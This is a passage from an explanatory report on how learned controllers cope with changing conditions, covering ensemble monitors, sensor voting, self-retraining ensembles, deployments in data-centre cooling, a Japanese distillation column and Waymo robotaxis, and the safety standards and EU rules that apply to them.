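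Distribution shift can make agreement even less informative. According to Rocha and colleagues, every ReLU network in an ensemble extrapolates in the same direction far from the training data, so the members agree even where the true relation curves away.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found an extreme case of shared failure in a simulated robot that pushes a block. They trained three networks separately to predict the next camera image in compressed form. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew 2.8-fold, but disagreement among the networks fell by 23%. A lighting change that had no effect on the physics raised disagreement by 13%. With the threshold set so that disagreement triggered an alarm in 5% of normal runs, it triggered one in only 2% of slippery runs.

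The networks' predictions depended little on how the block had been moving. When Khan and Šiljak removed the motion from the earlier images, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent. The training data contained only one level of friction, so learning to use the motion would have helped little. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help, because no member would use the information that reveals the change.

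The three networks had received only about 5% of the original model's training, and the test covered one task. But the original model also did not respond to the block's motion. The residual did respond, roughly doubling on the slippery floor.

### Voting with two or three channels

With three sensors, a controller can use the median, or middle, reading. If the sensors on the example plant read 0, 0.1 and 5, the average is 1.7 but the median is 0.1. One faulty sensor can't move the median outside the range of the two healthy readings.

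Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong. If they read 0 and 5, either could be right, and their average is wrong in both cases. Many two-channel systems therefore stop or switch to a backup when the channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which disconnects if its two programs continue to differ by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turns the signals red. The revised MCAS software on the 737 MAX takes the same approach.

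Stopping doesn't work for the example plant, which runs away without control. But a plant model can sometimes settle the disagreement. If the state was near zero one step ago, the actuator could have moved it by at most about 1, so a sudden reading of 5 must be false. A sensor that drifts by 0.01 per step would still pass this check.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the answer with the most votes was often a shared mistake. Similarly, in Nagao and Machida's driving test, a majority vote among five detectors scored 0.559 on a standard accuracy measure, slightly below the 0.588 of the best detector alone.

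### Different sensors, models and controllers

Channels are less likely to share errors if they use different information. For example, a pressure sensor at the bottom of a tank measures the liquid level through the weight of the liquid above it, while a radar sensor above the tank times an echo from the surface. If the liquid becomes less dense, the pressure sensor reads too low but the radar isn't affected. Foam can disturb the radar echo but hardly affects the pressure. With two pressure sensors, both would read too low in the less dense liquid, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

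Engineers can also check a learned estimate against physics. In the earlier soft-sensor example, a half-strength actuator left the estimate at zero, with a command of −0.5, while the true state was wrong. If a separate instrument measures the steady load of 0.3, the plant model predicts that this command should lower the estimated state by 0.2 per step. The estimate stays at zero instead, which reveals the fault. Without the load measurement, the check would miss the fault because a larger load would explain the same readings.

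The same principle applies to controllers. A control law derived from a plant model isn't affected by the gap in the records that made one learned copy's performance degrade. But both controllers use the same actuator, so neither can recover the plant once the actuator is too weak.

### An ensemble that retrains itself

Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, use an ensemble of networks with different inputs to repair a policy while it runs. Each network receives a different random subset of the sensors, so a faulty sensor affects only some networks. Each network outputs a command and a measure of its uncertainty. At each step, the system combines the commands, giving more weight to commands with lower uncertainty, and then retrains every network slightly towards the combined command.

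In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, adding an offset of 0.1 to one joint-angle reading left the robot unable to walk. No ensemble recovered without retraining. Over 100 episodes of retraining, ensembles whose members received each sensor with a probability of 50% or 70% returned close to their original performance, while an ensemble whose members received every sensor did not recover. The consensus in the ensembles that recovered was therefore too poor for walking at first but good enough to learn from. When a joint sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial.

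Each of these tests involved a fault in one sensor. In a separate test, increasing noise affected two readings, and a two-legged robot travelled farther before collapsing with retraining than without it. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested mixed faults in several sensors, faults that depend on the robot's actions, or a physical robot.

The retraining can also spread an error. Suppose three members control the example plant, each applying the engineer's law to its own sensor, and the system uses their average command. If two sensors start reading 1 too low, the plant settles at 0.86 instead of zero. The members' commands differ by 0.9, so an operator can see that something is wrong. If every member then learns to give the average command, the plant stays at 0.86 but the disagreement disappears. With only one faulty sensor, the plant would settle at 0.43 if the system used the average command,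 but at zero if it used the median.

Lemmel and colleagues rely on confidence to avoid this, because they expect members with faulty inputs to be less certain. But a network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a wrong member reports a variance of 0.01 and a correct one reports 0.16. Under their formulas, the consensus lies 94% of the way from the correct command to the wrong one. The retraining rule gives the correct member a weight of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.57, so the correct member changes more.

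Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the members also matters. Their formula gives the last member half the total weight when all members are equally confident, however many there are. A fault in that member would therefore do much more harm than the same fault in the first.

Some faults produce no disagreement for the ensemble to learn from. If the actuator weakens, every member with a working sensor still issues the command it learned for a healthy actuator. Because these commands agree, retraining leaves the members unchanged while the recoverable limit shrinks.

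Engineers could reduce the risk of a wrong consensus by withholding one sensor from every member and using it only as a check. If its readings moved away from the setpoint while the members' outputs converged, the system could stop retraining and restore the original networks. The controller would have one fewer sensor, and the check would still fail if the withheld sensor had the same fault.

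## Learned controllers in service and the rules that apply to them

Researchers have tested most of the monitors, fallbacks and ensembles described above in simulators or on small machines. A few learned controllers run full-sized equipment every day. Their operators usually keep the learned part within fixed limits and have an older control method ready to take over. Outsiders can judge the results more easily for cars than for factories, because US manufacturers must report vehicle safety defects, while plant operators who switch off a poor controller rarely have to tell anyone.

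### Data-centre cooling

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, first tested neural networks that recommended settings for the cooling system of a live data centre. DeepMind (2016) reported that they cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. But operators had to vet and carry out each recommendation themselves, which took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling in several data centres directly.

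Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints. The chosen action must pass a list of constraints written by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks it against a separate list before carrying it out.

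If the AI breaks a safety constraint anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state without subjecting the equipment to a sudden change. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the site's conventional rules. Google accepted smaller savings to keep the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed.

The savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. They measured the savings against the cooling system's efficiency before AI control, which can't fully separate the effect of learning from other changes at the sites.

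*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test of a similar system, run with the equipment company Trane at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It alternated daily with Trane's conventional rules for three months at each site. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The cooling systems used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the conventional rules beforehand.

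The first obstacle was a lack of variation in the historical data, as in the example plant's log, which contained only one command for each state. Trane's rules were deterministic and often kept the same settings throughout the data. The networks learned to predict energy use from the other measurements alone. Their prediction errors were small, but the networks were useless for choosing settings.

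The researchers found this by testing the networks' responses directly. In one check, they raised or lowered the chilled-water setpoint by 0.5 °F and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from the physics and the records. They also favoured training data from days when the AI was in control, because it had tried a wider range of settings.

Several conditions changed during the trials or could be expected to change:

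- Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once.
- Temperature sensors drifted. With one chiller running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared pipe should have agreed, but they didn't always. At one point a recalibration made the readings jump.
- Engineers changed the software that passed the AI's settings to the equipment several times.

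The system retrained every day on all the data it had collected. It also learned to compensate for some sensor errors, which helps only until someone repairs the sensor. Luo and colleagues couldn't measure how much each of their remedies contributed, because testing them separately would have taken longer than the trials allowed.

The AI had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee that it met the limits on settings, but it could meet the limits on measurements only if its predictions were right. At each step it sampled 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and removed those predicted to break a limit, with an extra margin when its networks disagreed. It still broke some limits on measurements, about as often as the conventional rules did. Some of those limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

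As a side effect, the alternating schedule helped safety, because the conventional controller ran the building every other day and a fault in it would have been noticed quickly. A fallback that runs only in emergencies can be broken for months before anyone notices.

There is much less public evidence about how Google's own system performs now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as an active deployment but repeats the savings from 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 2016 result as still the industry's best-known benchmark. The institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may not indicate what another site could achieve.

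### A distillation column in Japan

The chemical company ENEOS Materials uses reinforcement learning for a task that conventional controllers hadn't solved. At its plant in Yokkaichi, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A learned policy from the automation company Yokogawa now makes those adjustments.

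Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. Engineers then reviewed the policy and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted.

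The policy took direct control in January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. At their old pace, operators would have made more than 3,300 rounds of adjustments in that time. The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation.

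Outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C over that year, and the composition of the feedstock changed daily. The plant was also modified during the shutdown, but the same policy could still be used. Steam consumption for this task was 40% lower than under manual control, but this doesn't show how much better the policy was than a well-designed automatic controller.

Fixed rules limit the policy's commands. The plant's existing alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which are separate safety devices that block or stop an operation in dangerous conditions. Operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional control. According to Sakura, the policy had run for more than four years by 2026, including shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

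This is the best public example of a learned policy handling real changes in a chemical plant, but it covers a single column. If problems occur at random at a constant rate, four years without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one every 16 months. The evidence also comes from the seller and a satisfied customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report. Neither account gives the size of the level deviations or how often the fixed rules overrode the policy.

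The record for industrial plants in general is even more limited. Yokogawa called this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant anywhere, based on a search of public sources in March 2023. Companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure that caused no accident, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that such controllers are reliable.

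### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars leave a fuller record. In the cars of Alphabet's Waymo, learned models interpret the sensor data and help choose the car's path. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, and Waymo has offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020. According to the Miami Herald, it was operating in 10 major cities by May 2026 and providing over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million trips occurs about every two weeks.

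Rare conditions can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopping at dark traffic lights, some with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

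Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars were already designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to the company's remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe. The outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

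Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so no car waits long. If an outage raises requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after five minutes 100 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another 10 minutes, even though all the cars and staff are working as intended.

The cars all fell back on the same remote staff, who could keep up only while the cars needed help at different times. The power cut made many cars need help at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

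Disrupted mobile phone networks may have been a further cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted these networks and describes the risk of cars losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the number of requests, but both could have contributed, since a car that can't send its request also has to wait.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. Some robotaxis had blocked others. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

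Stopping is usually the safest fallback for a single car, but it can be dangerous for a whole fleet, because hundreds of stopped cars could obstruct an evacuation or the emergency services after an earthquake or a fire.

Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions in unusual conditions. Limiting how many cars may wait for help at once, and withdrawing the others in an orderly way, would address the overload more directly.

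### Recalls in 2026

Waymo's recalls provide official accounts of failures in other unusual conditions. These recalls are usually software updates, so the cars stay in service or return to it quickly.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed at a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit but still drove into the water. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might slow but not stop when it detects a possibly impassable lane. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, lists 3,791 driving systems with this fault.

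The software could therefore detect the danger and still respond to it wrongly. To prevent this, a monitor would have had to stop the car as well as flag the flood as unfamiliar. Waymo first restricted where and when the cars could drive by tightening their weather limits and updating their maps. TTNews reports that it also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

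Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving, according to the NHTSA (2026) recall notice. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the cars continued to operate on ordinary streets. Such restrictions are a practical way to handle a newly discovered weakness, because the company can impose them in a day and take longer to fix the software.

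The problem came back in a similar form. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two November recalls, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals. Road closures may vary more than the earlier remedy allowed for, although the new cases could also have a separate cause.

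Some failures happen in familiar conditions. In late 2025, Waymo cars received 12 citations linked to a fault that let them move past stopped school buses. School buses with flashing red lights are common in the United States. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to software that wrongly prioritised moving out of other vehicles' way over staying still for the bus.

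Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and said they now handled such situations better than human drivers. But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Of the three faults with a documented cause, only the one in construction zones may have been a failure to recognise the surroundings, and that is one of two possible explanations. In the flood and school-bus faults, the car responded wrongly to something it had detected. None of the three was a case of slow drift, but drift is not necessarily rare in cars, since a sensor that gradually loses accuracy may not cause any single event that leads to a recall.

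### The joint guidance of December 2025

In 2025, nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice for plants and other critical infrastructure, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

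The agencies define model drift as a loss of accuracy over time caused by new data that the training data did not represent. They add that changes to a production process can also affect a model. This matters because a plant can change while the model's inputs still resemble its training data, as with the soft sensor described earlier.

To catch drift, operators should set safe operating bounds for their equipment, record a known good state they can return to, and log the inputs and outputs of each AI component. The agencies want operators to know how often a monitor will raise false alarms and to compare that with how often real faults occur.

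Operators should also decide in advance when to return to a system without AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a set threshold for performance or safety. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control. The agencies don't suggest values for these thresholds, which would differ greatly between a water works and a power station. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need for manual control, and recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

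The agencies advise operators to limit what AI can control directly without a person in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. They also warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. ENEOS Materials followed much of this advice years before it was published. But since the six-month trial, its control policy has run without anyone approving each command, and most of its value comes from running this way. A person could approve each command from a controller that adjusts a valve every 15 minutes, but not from one that issues ten commands a second.

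The advice on networks also suits monitoring better than control. The agencies prefer that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to their networks. This works well for a system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, but a cloud controller like Google's also needs a way to send commands back to the plant.

The agencies warn most firmly about large language models, which they say can produce plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They add that language models are typically used for business tasks, while predictive models are more common close to the equipment.

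The document states that it imposes no requirements and that any action taken under it is voluntary. A summary by the NSA (2025), one of the US agencies involved, advises operators to adopt AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

### Safety standards

The nine agencies also note that most international AI standards are aimed at ordinary computing rather than industrial equipment, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards already in force for that equipment. Those older standards assume that engineers can specify what a safety function should do and trace each requirement to the code.

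The general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. It has four safety integrity levels, each with stricter reliability requirements than the one below, and it recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest. It has no specific rules for training data or distribution shift, but it calls for an analysis of effects and renewed verification for any modification to safety software. This would be hard to do for a network that retrains every day.

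The usual solution is to keep the learned controller outside the safety function. Separate interlocks then have to meet the standard, as they would in a plant without AI. The interlocks protect people and equipment from a bad command, but they don't ensure that the controller works well. A drifting policy could waste energy or spoil the product for months without tripping an interlock.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals directly with AI in safety-related systems. It classifies AI by its role and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. It also discusses conventional components that supervise a learned component or take over from it. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would add requirements.

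ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that traditional fault analysis misses, where every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. The San Francisco stoppage and the flooded road are both examples. Manufacturers following the standard must look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, test the ones they know about, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They must also keep watching for new ones after the vehicle is on sale, and can respond by restricting its use, much as Waymo did with freeways. US law doesn't require manufacturers to follow the standard.

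Aviation has taken a narrower approach. The industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The drafts concentrate on models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. Because the model no longer learns, it can't drift, but the aircraft and its sensors still age, so the surrounding system has to detect when conditions leave the defined range and provide a fallback.

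### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Because of the consistency requirement, the provider as well as the operator is responsible for dealing with drift.

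High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but does not require them in every case. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. A controller that retrains on data from its own operation has this kind of feedback loop. Other articles require human oversight and monitoring after sale.

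The Act would not cover all three deployments described above, even if they were all in Europe. Its high-risk list includes safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that only saves cooling energy may not count as a safety component. Cars and aircraft come under their own EU safety laws, and Article 15 can affect them only through later rules made under those laws.

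The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for the systems on that list, and August 2027 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.
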